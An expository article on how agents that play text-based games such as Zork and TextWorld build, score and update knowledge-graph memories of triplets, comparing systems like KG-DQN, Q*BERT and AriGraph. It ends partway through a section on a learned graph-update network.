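# Knowledge-graph memory in agents that play text-based games

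## Text games and the graph of what the agent believes

A text-based game describes an imaginary world in words and lets a player act in it by typing short commands. The genre became popular in the early 1980s, above all through Zork, in which the player explores an underground empire and collects its treasures. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the opening of Zork, which places the player in an open field west of a white house and mentions a small mailbox. When the player types "open mailbox", the program prints "Opening the small mailbox reveals a leaflet." When the player then types "take leaflet", it prints "Taken." A full game often lasts hundreds of turns, and the player earns points for solving puzzles and reaching new places.

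Players call every location a room, even an open field, and move between rooms with commands such as "go north". Rooms contain objects, and an object's properties determine what a player can do with it: a lamp is portable, a sandwich is portable and edible. Going north and then south does not always lead back to the start, and one trapdoor in Zork locks behind the player. In the classic games the player may type anything and has to find out which words the program recognizes, while choice-based games offer a list of commands. Researchers took up these games in larger numbers after 2015. That year, one group trained a neural network to play small artificial ones, according to Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas (2021) in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*. An agent is a program that plays by taking in text and putting out commands.

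According to the same survey, the main challenge for such agents is partial observability, meaning that the agent sees only part of the game's state at each step. The printed text covers the current room and the effect of the last command, and the commands "look" and "inventory" reprint only the surroundings and the player's possessions. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest. The agent's next move depends on whether it has already picked up or passed a blue key, which the current text may not show. The reply "Taken" is also ambiguous, since the game prints it whether the agent picks up a blue key or a red apple.

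An agent that keeps the whole transcript may still fail to use it. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had commercial chatbots of early 2026 play the first Zork game with the full conversation of the current run available to them. Several times, ChatGPT returned to the mailbox it had already opened, tried to open it again and found it empty. Gerrits suspects this happened because language models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input, a known weakness. Human players of these games draw maps, and a knowledge graph gives an agent a similar short record of what is where.

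### The game as a decision process

Côté and colleagues formalize a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The model has seven parts, ⟨S, A, T, Ω, O, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. One state s holds everything about the game at one moment, including the position and condition of every object and of the player.
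- A is the set of words from which the agent composes a command c. Later work often treats the whole command as one action. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion commands of four words, of which perhaps a hundred change anything in a given state.
- T(s′ | s, c) is the probability that command c turns state s into state s′. The word "Markov" means that s′ depends on s and c alone, and not on how the game reached s. In most games one outcome has probability 1, though Zork's first part contains some chance.
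- Ω is the set of observations, the texts that the program can print.
- O(o | s′, c) is the probability of text o when command c has led to state s′.
- R(s, c) is the reward, usually the points that the command earns.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent tries to maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], the expected sum of discounted rewards, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, set the discount factor γ to 0.9, so a point ten steps away counts for 0.35 and a point twenty steps away for 0.12. This discounting matters because even a perfect player of a typical game scores only once every 10 to 20 steps, according to an estimate by Côté and colleagues.

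The agent never receives s. It has only the history of commands and texts, and from these it could in theory compute a belief, a probability b(s) for every possible state. After each command c and text o the belief changes by the rule

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, c) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, c) b(s).

The sum carries every candidate state forward through the command. The factor O then removes the candidates that do not fit the printed text, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. This update is exact but infeasible to compute for a text game, because twenty movable objects with ten possible places each already give 10²⁰ states. A graph memory replaces the whole distribution with a single estimate, written as a list of facts. In *NeSyFS*, Xu and Fekri (2026) use a knowledge graph as this kind of belief state, adding facts after each step and removing outdated ones.

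### TextWorld, Jericho and ALFWorld

Most of the experiments take place in three environments. TextWorld, from Microsoft Research, generates new games. A logic engine builds rooms, objects and a quest, and a grammar turns the state into prose. Many experiments use its cooking games, in which the agent finds a recipe in a house, gathers the ingredients and prepares them. Cutting an ingredient the wrong way ends the game. The engine stores the state as a set of logical facts, so researchers can compare an agent's memory with the true state at any step.

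Hausknecht and colleagues introduced Jericho, which connects agents to games that people wrote for human players, such as Zork and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. These games have large maps and odd puzzles. Jericho exposes an internal tree that records which location or container holds each object, but the tree is only partly readable and omits some of the game's state.

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of text-based household tasks built on TextWorld, with a matching 3D simulation for every scene. It has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. One sample task, reproduced in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), is to put a pillow in an armchair. The opening text of a game lists the furniture in the room, but the agent has to find the movable objects itself, often by opening one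 drawer or cabinet after another.

### Triplets and the three graphs

A triplet is one stored fact in the form subject, relation, object, such as "knife, on, table". A knowledge graph is a network of triplets, with subjects and objects as nodes and each relation as a labeled edge from subject to object. The direction of an edge matters because "kitchen, east of, bedroom" and "bedroom, east of, kitchen" cannot both be true in an ordinary house. A triplet can also describe an object's condition, as in "fridge, is, closed", where "closed" is its own node. Xu and Fekri also store past events, with a past-tense verb as the relation.

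Graphs suit text games well. Adhikari and colleagues point out that a graph of this type can represent the full state of any TextWorld game. The graphs are also small. *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games* (Zelinka, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses data from cooking games with 99 possible nodes and 10 kinds of relation, where an average graph has 43 edges. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language-model agents represent their surroundings, compares free prose with structured records such as graphs. Prose is easy for a language model to write and read but does little to keep the account consistent, while structured records are easier to track and check.

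Zelinka and colleagues distinguish three graphs. The full graph contains everything true in the game at a given step, and only the game engine has it. The seen graph is the part of the full graph that the agent's observations have revealed so far. The belief graph is the one the agent has built, and ideally it equals the seen graph. RoomKG, a benchmark without any prose, illustrates the first two. *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (2026) describes its hidden world as a graph and each observation as the part of that graph around the current room.

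### A house with three rooms

In a small example house, the kitchen is east of the bedroom and the pantry is south of the kitchen. A knife lies on the kitchen table, a red apple is in the closed fridge and a potato is in the pantry. The agent starts in the bedroom and types "go east". The program prints a description of the kitchen, with a knife on the table, a closed fridge and an exit to the south. The table below gives the full graph and the seen graph at that moment, and a belief graph with three mistakes.

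| Triplet | Full graph | Seen graph | Belief graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| player, at, kitchen | yes | yes | yes |
| kitchen, east of, bedroom | yes | yes | yes |
| table, in, kitchen | yes | yes | yes |
| fridge, in, kitchen | yes | yes | yes |
| knife, on, table | yes | yes | yes |
| fridge, is, closed | yes | yes | no (missing) |
| pantry, south of, kitchen | yes | no | no |
| red apple, in, fridge | yes | no | no |
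| potato, in, pantry | yes | no | no |
| knife, in, fridge | no | no | yes (false) |
| player, at, bedroom | no | no | yes (stale) |

The full graph has nine triplets and the seen graph six. The agent knows of an exit to the south but not of a pantry behind it, and the closed fridge hides the apple. (Some agents also store the bare exit, as "kitchen, has exit, south"; the table leaves exits out to stay short.)

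A false triplet is a stored fact that was never true. An agent could store "knife, in, fridge" after misreading a description that mentions both things, and it may then go to the fridge for a knife that is on the table. A missing triplet is a fact that the agent read but did not store. Without "fridge, is, closed", the agent has no record that the kitchen contains an unopened container, and it may leave the apple behind. A stale triplet was once true but no longer is. If the agent keeps "player, at, bedroom" after moving to another room, its graph contains two current locations, and it may plan a route from the wrong one. This mistake is easy to make because, as Zelinka and colleagues note, the text after a "go" command does not mention the room the agent has left, so the agent has to work out from its own graph which fact to delete.

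The triplet "potato, in, pantry" is also absent from the belief graph, but it does not count as missing, because the agent has read nothing about the potato. A triplet absent from a belief graph may still be true. An agent that treated absent triplets as false would conclude that the house has no potato and stop looking.

Plain triplets also cannot express uncertainty. A fact is either in the graph or not, so the graph loses the probabilities of the exact belief. Some agents partly remedy this. Adhikari and colleagues' agent keeps a number between −1 and 1 for every possible triplet, representing the strength of the supposed relation. In *AriGraph*, Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024) instruct the language model that writes the triplets to word any assumption as a hypothesis, with a relation such as "could be".

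### Measuring a belief graph

Precision is the share of the stored triplets that are right, and recall is the share of the true triplets that the agent has stored. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high. The belief graph of the house holds seven triplets, five of them right, so its precision is 5/7, or 0.71. The seen graph holds six, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83, and F1 is 0.77. False and stale triplets lower precision, and missing triplets lower recall.

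The memory's score depends on which graph it is compared with. Against the full graph, the same memory has a recall of 5/9 and an F1 of 0.63, and even an agent that had stored everything it read without a mistake would reach an F1 of only 0.80. Both memory errors and rooms the agent has not yet visited lower this score. Zelinka and colleagues therefore compare with the seen graph, and Adhikari and colleagues train on it, because an agent can only learn to record the part of the world it has observed.

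F1 has two weaknesses as a measure of memory. It gives every triplet equal weight, although a wrong belief about the fridge may make the agent lose the game while one about the table does no harm. It also depends on wording. If the agent had stored "knife, lies on, table" instead of "knife, on, table", an exact comparison would count one false and one missing triplet, and F1 would fall from 0.77 to 0.62 with no loss of knowledge. This problem is mild in TextWorld studies with a fixed list of relations but severe when a language model generates the wording freely. Anokhin and colleagues gave up on scoring their graph against the true one for this reason, adding that information absent from the true graph is sometimes useful. They instead measured how fast the graph grew and changed, which shows whether the memory stabilizes but not whether it is correct.

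### Two kinds of agent, two uses of the graph

A reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose actions by trial and error on the game's score. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2018) built an early one with a graph memory in *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network condenses the graph into a vector, a list of numbers, and combines it with a second vector for the latest text. The agent uses the result to estimate how much reward will follow each command under consideration. How useful a triplet is to such an agent depends on training, which is long. Adhikari and colleagues ran 100,000 episodes of up to 50 steps each. But training can also, in principle, teach the network to adjust to regular errors in its graph, since those errors are present while it learns.

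In a language-model agent, a pretrained large language model chooses the actions, with a fresh prompt at each step. The model usually builds the graph too, by extracting triplets from the new text and merging them into the store. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) treats this sequence as the core of this kind of memory. In Anokhin and colleagues' agent, software selects the triplets that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt as text, along with the goal, the plan and the most recent observations. The model, a version of GPT-4, then picks one command from a list. Its weights never change, and it does not see the game's rewards, which are used only for evaluation. It can use triplets about objects and relations that no one listed in advance, whereas Adhikari and colleagues' trained agent works with a fixed vocabulary. But the model does not learn from play which triplets to distrust.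 "Knife, in, fridge" and "knife, on, table" appear in the prompt in the same form, and the model can use only its general knowledge and the latest observation to choose between them.

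## Extracting triplets from observations

Suppose the agent goes east from the bedroom of the example house and the game responds, "You are in the kitchen, where a knife lies on the table beside a closed fridge, and there is an exit to the south." A careful reader can now write down all six triplets of the seen graph and note the exit. One of the six, "kitchen, east of, bedroom", is not in the sentence but follows from the command "go east" and the room the agent just left.

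### Open information extraction and hand-written rules

Ammanabrolu and Riedl's 2018 agent, KG-DQN, extracts triplets from the text with OpenIE, a general-purpose program from Stanford for open information extraction. The extraction is "open" because the program has no preset list of relations. It breaks a sentence into short clauses and makes a triplet from each, taking the relation from the sentence's own words. The kitchen sentence would typically yield "you, are in, kitchen" and "knife, lies on, table".

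OpenIE's developers did not design it for games, and it misses relations that any player infers from the usual form of a room description. Ammanabrolu and Riedl's example is the phrase "There is an exit to the north", which mentions no room, although the exit plainly belongs to the room the player is in. They therefore add four rules:

- The agent links the current room to each item in it, as in "kitchen, has, fridge".
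- It links the room to its exits, as in "kitchen, has, exit to south".
- After a move it links the two rooms by the direction in the command. Going east from the bedroom to the kitchen gives "kitchen, east of, bedroom".
- After every action it deletes the triplets about the node "you", except those about the player's possessions.

They kept the rules few so that the same set would work for games with other themes. The rule for linking rooms is the most dependable because it needs only the command and the names of the two rooms. The rules for items and exits still depend on phrasing, which TextWorld varies on purpose. One description in the paper mentions an exit with the words "Why not try going north, that entranceway is unguarded". A rule that looked for the word "exit" would miss it. The same description jokes that the player gains information through a technique they call "looking", and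 OpenIE may well extract a useless triplet from that, such as "you, gain, information". Adjectives can also lead to duplicate nodes. In the kitchen sentence, OpenIE may treat "closed fridge" as an object's name. Once the agent has opened the fridge and the game prints "fridge" alone, the graph has two nodes for one object.

In Ammanabrolu and Riedl's ten-room games, an observation averages 67.5 words and adds 7.2 new triplets to the graph. In their twenty-room games, it averages 94 words and adds 10.5 triplets. Both work out to about one triplet for every nine words, but the counts cover everything OpenIE extracted, including any triplets from jokes in the text.

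### Extraction by question answering

*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien et al., 2020) replaced OpenIE with a question-answering model. At every step, its agent, Q\*BERT, asks the model where it is, what objects are around it and what it is carrying, and then which attributes each object has. Fixed rules turn the answers into triplets such as "you, in, kitchen", "fridge, in, kitchen", "you, have, sword" and "egg, is, treasure". (The written rules use "kitchen, has, fridge" for room contents, but the graphs in the paper use "in".) As in KG-DQN, the agent links rooms by the direction of its last command.

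The model is ALBERT, a compact variant of the language model BERT. The researchers started from a version trained on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about general passages of text, then trained it further on Jericho-QA, their own set of 221,453 questions about text games. To build Jericho-QA, they ran two agents through the Jericho games, one following a complete solution and one acting at random, and took the correct answers from the game engine. They left the nine games on which they planned to test Q\*BERT out of the training data and used another 56,667 questions from those games for testing.

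ALBERT answers by picking words out of the text it receives, so the agent gives it the room description, the inventory and the game's last reply, followed by a list of about a hundred attributes for ALBERT to choose from.

For the kitchen sentence, correct answers would give the agent's location and put the knife, the table and the fridge in the kitchen. The graph would still lack "knife, on, table", because no question covers where in the room an object is. No question covers exits either. The graph would also lack "fridge, is, closed", because the attribute list contains "open", "openable" and "locked" but not "closed". A closed fridge would differ from an open one only in lacking the triplet "fridge, is, open", which is also missing when the model fails to detect that a fridge is open.

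### Q\*BERT's graph of the opening of Zork

Ammanabrolu and colleagues print the graphs that Q\*BERT built in its first steps through Zork. The game names the open field where it starts "West of House", and its description mentions a boarded front door besides the mailbox. The agent's first graph has six triplets:

- you, in, west
- door, in, west
- mailbox, in, west
- door, is, animate
- mailbox, is, animate
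- west, is, animate

The model shortened the name "West of House" to "west", which is also a direction. Later, in the kitchen of the white house, the description mentions a passage to the west, so the model extracts "west" as an object in the room and adds "west, in, kitchen" to the graph. This connects the node for the starting field to the kitchen, although no passage joins the two places, and a program searching the graph for a route could find one that does not exist.

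The attribute triplets contain almost no information. After two moves the graph has 24 triplets. Ten of them assign attributes, and the attribute is always "animate", even for the path, the trees, and the directions north and east. The error may come from the training data, since the correct answer for a sheet of paper in the paper's sample question is "legible, animate". It probably does little harm, because a network can learn in training to ignore a label that everything has.

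Three later mistakes look more harmful. When the agent opens the small window behind the house, the graph gains "windows, is, open". But the node "windows" stands for the boarded windows on the north side, and the node "window", which stands for the open one, has no such triplet. After the agent climbs through, the graph contains "behind_house, in, kitchen". The command was probably "go in", so the agent seems to have used the direction "in" as the relation, but the graph also uses "in" to mark what a room contains. Finally, the kitchen description mentions a brown sack and a bottle on the table, but of these the graph has only the table. Q\*BERT can use only objects from its graph in a command, so at this point it cannot type "take sack".

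### Extraction accuracy and game score

Ammanabrolu and colleagues test the question answering in two ways. Exact match is the percentage of questions the model answers with exactly the right words. F1 measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one, rather than overlap between triplets. Both scores pool questions about locations, objects, possessions and attributes. To judge the effect on play, they compare Q\*BERT with KG-A2C, an earlier agent by Ammanabrolu and Matthew Hausknecht that trains in the same way but extracts its triplets with OpenIE. Game scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of five training runs.

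| Game | Exact match (%) | Word F1 (%) | KG-A2C score | Q\*BERT score | Q\*BERT ÷ KG-A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentari | 63.9 | 68.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 0.95 |
| Detective | 60.3 | 63.2 | 207.9 | 246.1 | 1.18 |
| Balances | 55.3 | 56.5 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| Ludicorp | 52.3 | 60.0 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 0.99 |
| Temple | 48.9 | 49.2 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 1.04 |
| Zork I | 40.0 | 44.6 | 34 | 33.6 | 0.99 |
| Library | 36.8 | 46.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 0.70 |
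| Ztuu | 28.7 | 29.8 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Deephome | 8.0 | 9.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Even in the game with the highest accuracy, more than a third of the answers are not exactly right. The two accuracy columns differ little, so most of the inexact answers are not close to correct. On Zork I, an average word overlap of only about 8% between the inexact answers and the correct ones would produce the F1 of 44.6.

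Ammanabrolu and colleagues report "a direct correlation" between the quality of the extracted graph and Q\*BERT's performance. They point to Detective, where accuracy is high and Q\*BERT beats KG-A2C, and to Ztuu, where accuracy is low and it loses. The other games give this little support. Pentari has the most accurate extraction, but Q\*BERT scores slightly below KG-A2C there. Exact match is almost the same on Library and Zork I, but Q\*BERT scores 30% below KG-A2C on Library and 1% below it on Zork I. On Deephome, where the model answers one question in twelve correctly, the two agents tie. Ranking the nine games by exact match and by the last column gives a rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without Deephome, where both agents score only one point, the correlation rises to 0.45, which could easily occur by chance with eight games.

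This comparison is a poor test of whether extraction quality matters. KG-A2C's graphs have errors too, and the table doesn't give their accuracy, so we can't tell in which games question answering improved the graph or by how much. The test questions also come from complete solutions and random play, so they cover places that neither agent reached. Ammanabrolu and colleagues have better evidence for the narrower claim that a cleaner graph speeds up learning. Q\*BERT's final scores are comparable to KG-A2C's on seven of the nine games, but it reaches them in fewer steps.

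### Prompting a language model

Anokhin and colleagues need no training data for extraction. At each step, their system AriGraph sends the observation to a large language model with written guidelines for turning it into triplets. The guidelines ask for the following:

- A triplet has at most seven words. Its subject and object must be single things, while the relation may be longer. "John, position, engineer in Google" has to become two triplets, "John, position, engineer" and "John, work at, Google".
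- The model should connect distant parts of the text. If the description opens with the room's name and ends with an exit to the east, the triplet is "location, has exit, east".
- One object can need several triplets, such as "kitchen, contains, apple" and "apple, is on, table".
- If the agent reads a note or a book, the model must store what it contains, as in "knight, needs to kill, dragon".
- When the agent takes something, the triplet must be "item, is in, inventory" and nothing else.

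The guidelines also forbid triplets such as "you, are in, location" and the use of "none" as a subject or object. Anokhin and colleagues give no reasons, but both bans make sense. The player's location changes with almost every move, and the software can track it separately. A node named "none" would link all the game's empty containers to one another.

Several of these instructions restate KG-DQN's hand-written rules, especially the one about exits. The language model applies them more flexibly, since it can recognize an "unguarded entranceway" as an exit without a pattern for it. The prompt is also somewhat specific to the cooking games in which Anokhin and colleagues then tested the agent, with sample triplets such as "apple, to be, grilled", "recipe, requires, potato" and "stove, used for, frying".

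The table below shows what each method would store for the kitchen sentence if it worked as its paper describes.

| Fact | KG-DQN | Q\*BERT | AriGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's location | you, are in, kitchen | you, in, kitchen | (forbidden) |
| The knife on the table | knife, lies on, table | knife, in, kitchen | knife, is on, table |
| The closed fridge | kitchen, has, closed fridge | fridge, in, kitchen; fridge, is, openable | kitchen, contains, fridge; fridge, state, closed |
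| The exit | kitchen, has, exit to south | (no question about it) | kitchen, has exit, south |
| The way back | kitchen, east of, bedroom | kitchen, east, bedroom | kitchen, east of, bedroom |

### Fixed and free relations

Q\*BERT uses a short fixed list of relations. KG-DQN copies the wording of relations from the text, and AriGraph leaves it to the language model. The network that processes Q\*BERT's graph learns a separate weight matrix for each relation, so the relations must be known before training starts. KG-DQN's network doesn't have this requirement because it ignores relation labels. Its equations use only the words in each node and whether an edge joins two nodes, so it treats "knife, on, table" and "knife, under, table" as the same.

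An agent with a fixed list of relations cannot store a fact that none of them can express. This hardly matters in TextWorld, whose engine builds its games from a small set of relations, but it is a serious limitation in games written for human players. Q\*BERT's relations, for example, cannot record what a note reveals or what a recipe requires.

Free wording lets the agent store such facts, but the same fact can then enter the graph in several forms. For example, Anokhin and colleagues' extraction prompt has "room x, has exit, east", while their description of exploration has "kitchen, has an unexplored exit, south". They also write both "hall, east of, kitchen" and "Room K, is west of, Room I". A language model reading the triplets can recognize that these variants mean much the same, but ordinary software has more difficulty. AriGraph finds unexplored exits with a function that relies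 on hand-written knowledge of which triplets represent exits, and it might miss a triplet worded as "kitchen, leads, south". The step that removes outdated triplets also has to recognize an old fact when it is worded differently.

Nodes can be duplicated in the same way. AriGraph's graph can contain separate, unconnected nodes for "grill" and "grilling". The system uses a separate neural network to compare triplets by meaning, so a search for "grill" can still return "bbq, used for, grilling", but the duplicates stay in the graph. Anokhin and colleagues also let agents take random actions in a house-cleaning game while different language models built the graph, and the graph grew more slowly with better models. Weaker models may have written more duplicates, though more false triplets would also make the graph grow faster.

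Some systems fall between a fixed list of relations and free wording. Xu and Fekri allow three forms of triplet (a relationship between two things, an attribute with its value, and a past event) but leave the words inside them free. AriGraph fixes only the wording "item, is in, inventory" and leaves the rest of its vocabulary free. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) rewards an agent when a new triplet in its graph of the game also appears in a graph of a short example story, such as one about having breakfast before work, so the two graphs must match word for word. It reuses Q\*BERT's question answering for the game text. In the story graph, it replaces each verb with the name of its class in VerbAtlas, a reference work that sorts verbs by meaning, so "live" becomes "EXIST_LIVE". This list of relations is fixed but long enough for ordinary prose.

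When triplets can be worded freely, scoring a graph also requires a more tolerant method. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026), a study of graphs that language models build from general text, turns each triplet into a sentence and computes its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. A stored triplet matches a correct one if their embeddings are similar enough. The method then sorts the unmatched triplets into those with the wrong relation, those with the wrong things, extra ones and missing ones. "Knife, lies on, table" would match "knife, on, table". But "the fridge is open" and "the fridge is closed" also tend to have similar embeddings, as do "the kitchen is east of the bedroom" and its reverse. A loose threshold would accept these errors, which are serious for a game agent.

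### How accurately language models extract game state

Few studies have measured how accurately current language models turn game text into stored facts. Three studies from 2026 come close, and each measures something slightly different.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, come closest to scoring a belief graph. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen on logged TextWorld games. The model reads the history so far, writes a list of facts, and then predicts the game's next text from only those facts and the next command. To make scoring possible, the researchers restricted the model to the game engine's relation names, though the method doesn't require this. On observations that depend on at least four facts, the lists reached an F1 of 0.22 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 0.33 with the 4-billion one and 0.53 with the 32-billion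 one.

This scoring is stricter than an F1 against the seen graph. Gao and colleagues count as correct only the facts needed to produce the game's next text, so a true fact about a room the agent has left lowers precision. They also trained the models only to predict text, not on correct states. Still, an F1 of 0.53 with a fixed vocabulary is too low to treat a state written by a model of this size as the truth.

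Gao and colleagues also trained a version in which the model could still read the full history when predicting. With the largest model, this version predicted the next text almost as well as the one without the history (an F1 of 0.69 against 0.71), but its written state was worse (0.43 against 0.53). When a model can go back to the original text, errors in the stored facts have little effect on its performance. Many language-model agents have recent observations in the prompt along with the triplets, so a good game score is weak evidence that their graph is correct.

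In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have agents complete tasks in 30 TextWorld houses and then answer 1,967 questions, such as where the apple is or which key fits a lock. If the agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer is that it cannot be known. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions about locations, 45.7% of those about directions, 35.9% of those about properties such as "locked", and 50.2% overall. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to a lack of exploration, since agents finish the task without trying the other doors and boxes. The overall score is hard to interpret, though. Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but answered 58.6% of the questions correctly, possibly because an agent that has seen less faces more questions whose correct answer is "cannot be known".

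Reading a single text is much easier for recent models. In *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), language models play a strategy game through text. The researchers gave nine models, from first to last place in their tournament, 200 questions about 40 observations from real games and checked the answers against the engine. All nine answered between 96% and 100% correctly, including questions that required a step of inference from the map. TextCraft's observations are orderly lists of units, positions and resources with a small map, which are easier to read than Zork's prose. But the result makes it unlikely that today's strongest models would often mistake "West of House" for "west", as Q\*BERT did. Their errors are more likely to come from choosing which facts to store and how to word them, and from combining what they read at different steps.

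## Updating the graph after each action

Almost every command changes the game's state, so after each step the agent has to merge the triplets extracted from the new text into its graph and remove old ones that no longer hold. Removing triplets is harder than adding them, because a game's text describes what is now true and rarely mentions what has stopped being true.

### Add and delete commands

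Zelinka and colleagues write each graph update as a list of add and delete commands. The command add(node1, node2, relation) adds an edge from node1 to node2, creating either node if it is missing. The command delete(node1, node2, relation) removes that edge, or has no effect if the edge doesn't exist. The relation comes last, so the triplet "knife, on, table" becomes (knife, table, on).

Suppose the agent in the example house has just entered the kitchen, and its belief graph equals the seen graph, with six triplets. It now takes the knife and goes south.

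| Agent types | Game prints | Commands for the graph |
|---|---|---|
| take knife | Taken. | add(knife, inventory, in); delete(knife, table, on) |
| go south | You are in the pantry. You see a potato. | add(player, pantry, at); add(pantry, kitchen, south_of); add(potato, pantry, in); delete(player, kitchen, at) |

The graph then has eight triplets, all true. An agent that only added triplets would have ten, including the stale "knife, on, table" and "player, at, kitchen". Its recall would still be perfect, but its precision would be 0.80 and its F1 0.89. It would keep another stale triplet each time it took an object or entered a room, so after it had visited all three rooms, its graph would list the player in each of them.

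The agent cannot infer either deletion from the printed text alone. "Taken." does not mention the knife, so to write delete(knife, table, on), the agent needs its typed command to identify the knife and its graph to find where the knife was. After "go south", the agent needs its previous location both to make the deletion and to add the triplet that places the pantry south of the kitchen.

Taking an object produces the same pair of changes in other games. In *Infusing Commonsense World Models with Graph Knowledge*, Gurung, Komeili and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict changes to the graph of LIGHT, a fantasy text adventure with crowdsourced settings. For "wizard get staff", the correct answer is one line that adds "wizard, is carrying, staff" and one that deletes "staff, is inside, room". In the largest of these tasks, the input, which includes the game text and the graph,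 averages about 1,850 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correct answer has 15.

An agent could instead rewrite its whole graph at every step, but it would have to copy all the unchanged triplets without error. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021), in *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments*, measured the effect on accuracy using Worldformer, a neural network that predicts the next graph from the current text, the current graph and the chosen command. In their nine test games, the next graph has 8.7 triplets on average, of which 3.4 are new. Worldformer reached a triplet F1 of 31% when it wrote out the whole next graph and 41% when it wrote only the new triplets. Both figures are low partly because the network must make its prediction before the game replies, so it has to guess what an unvisited room contains.

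### Rules for deletion

KG-DQN, Ammanabrolu and Riedl's 2018 agent, has only one deletion rule. After every action, it removes all triplets about "you" except possessions. When the agent goes south from the kitchen, this rule removes "you, are in, kitchen" without the agent needing to work out which room it left, and OpenIE extracts "you, are in, pantry" from the new description.

This rule needs no training and updates the fact that changes most often, the player's location. It also corrects any mistake about that location at the next step. But it requires every observation to name the current room, since after a bare "Taken." the graph would contain no location for the player. The rule also doesn't remove outdated facts about objects. When the agent takes the knife, the graph gains "you, have, knife", but "knife, lies on, table" stays in it for the rest of the game. If the agent later drops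 the knife in the pantry, none of the four published rules removes "you, have, knife".

For Worldformer, Ammanabrolu and Riedl derive all deletions from the additions, so the network only has to write additions. They rely on three properties of most game worlds: rooms do not move relative to one another, an object or character is in only one place at a time, and an object cannot have contradictory attributes, such as open and closed. They look up contradictory attributes in WordNet, a database of word meanings. In one of their sample scenes, the player takes a coil of wire, which adds the triplet "you, have, coil of wire". Because the wire can be in only one place, "coil of wire, in, meeting area" is deleted. A comparison network that wrote both additions and deletions produced about five lines per step instead of 3.4.

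Worldformer gets the wire right in this scene, but it also writes "you, in, dragon statue" about a statue the player is carrying. False additions like this one do more harm when additions trigger deletions. If an agent misreads a text and adds "knife, in, fridge", the one-place rule also deletes the true triplet "knife, on, table". The rule also needs some knowledge of which places contain others, or it will treat "knife, on, table" and "knife, in, kitchen" as a contradiction.

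### Replacement by a language model

Rules like these require a fixed list of relations, because they must specify which ones conflict. AriGraph's relations can be worded freely, so Anokhin and colleagues use a language model to find conflicts. After the model extracts the new triplets, the software collects every stored triplet that shares a node with them. The model then receives both lists and pairs each outdated triplet with the new one that replaces it. The software deletes the outdated triplets and adds all the new ones.

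In one example from the prompt, the player picks up a broom. The graph contains "kitchen, contains, broom" and "broom, is on, floor", and the new triplet "broom, is in, inventory" replaces both. Most of the prompt, however, is meant to keep the model from replacing too many triplets. "Apple, has been, sliced" stays in the graph when "apple, has been, grilled" is added, because an apple can be both. "Brush, used for, painting" stays when the agent learns that the brush is in the art class. Anokhin and colleagues tell the model several times to keep the old triplet if it is unsure.

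They justify this by the risk of losing important information, and the two possible mistakes do have very different costs. Suppose the model wrongly keeps "knife, is on, table" after the agent has taken the knife. The graph also contains "knife, is in, inventory", so the model that chooses the actions may see both triplets and can check the inventory. Now suppose the model wrongly deletes "potato, to be, sliced", which the agent read in a cookbook several rooms away. Nothing in the graph shows that a fact is gone, so the agent has no reason to return to the cookbook, and a potato cut the wrong way ends the game. (AriGraph also stores the original observations, which may still supply the recipe if the memory search selects the right one.)

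Keeping doubtful triplets suits some games better than others. Anokhin and colleagues note that in their treasure hunts the agent mainly has to avoid losing information, while in their house-cleaning game it is more important to filter out old locations of objects. Of their three types of game, cleaning is the only one in which the agent did clearly worse than the best human players. Too many old locations in the graph could explain this, but they did not test a prompt that favors removing doubtful triplets.

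Later systems update their graphs in a similar way. *PersonalAI* (2025), a comparison of graph memories for personal assistants, uses the AriGraph prompt almost word for word, including the broom and the statement that a player takes actions. Xu and Fekri's agent also removes outdated triplets, but it never needs to delete those about past events, such as "player, took, knife", because they remain true.

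### A learned command generator

Zelinka and colleagues studied a neural network that learns to write the add and delete commands itself, and they measured how accurate its graph was at the end of a game. Ammanabrolu and Riedl did not measure this for KG-DQN.

The researchers built their data set from the cooking games of a TextWorld competition. In each game they followed the engine's full solution and tried five random commands after every step. The data therefore include some of the detours that an agent without the solution would make. Each of the 322,338 data points consists of the seen graph before a command, the command, the game's reply and the seen graph afterward. On average, a reply has 29 tokens and requires 3.1 commands to update the graph.

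One part of the network encodes the command and the reply, and another encodes the previous graph. A third part combines them by relating each word to the nodes and each node to the words. The last part generates the graph commands one word at a time. It can copy words from the reply, which helps with names that did not occur in training.

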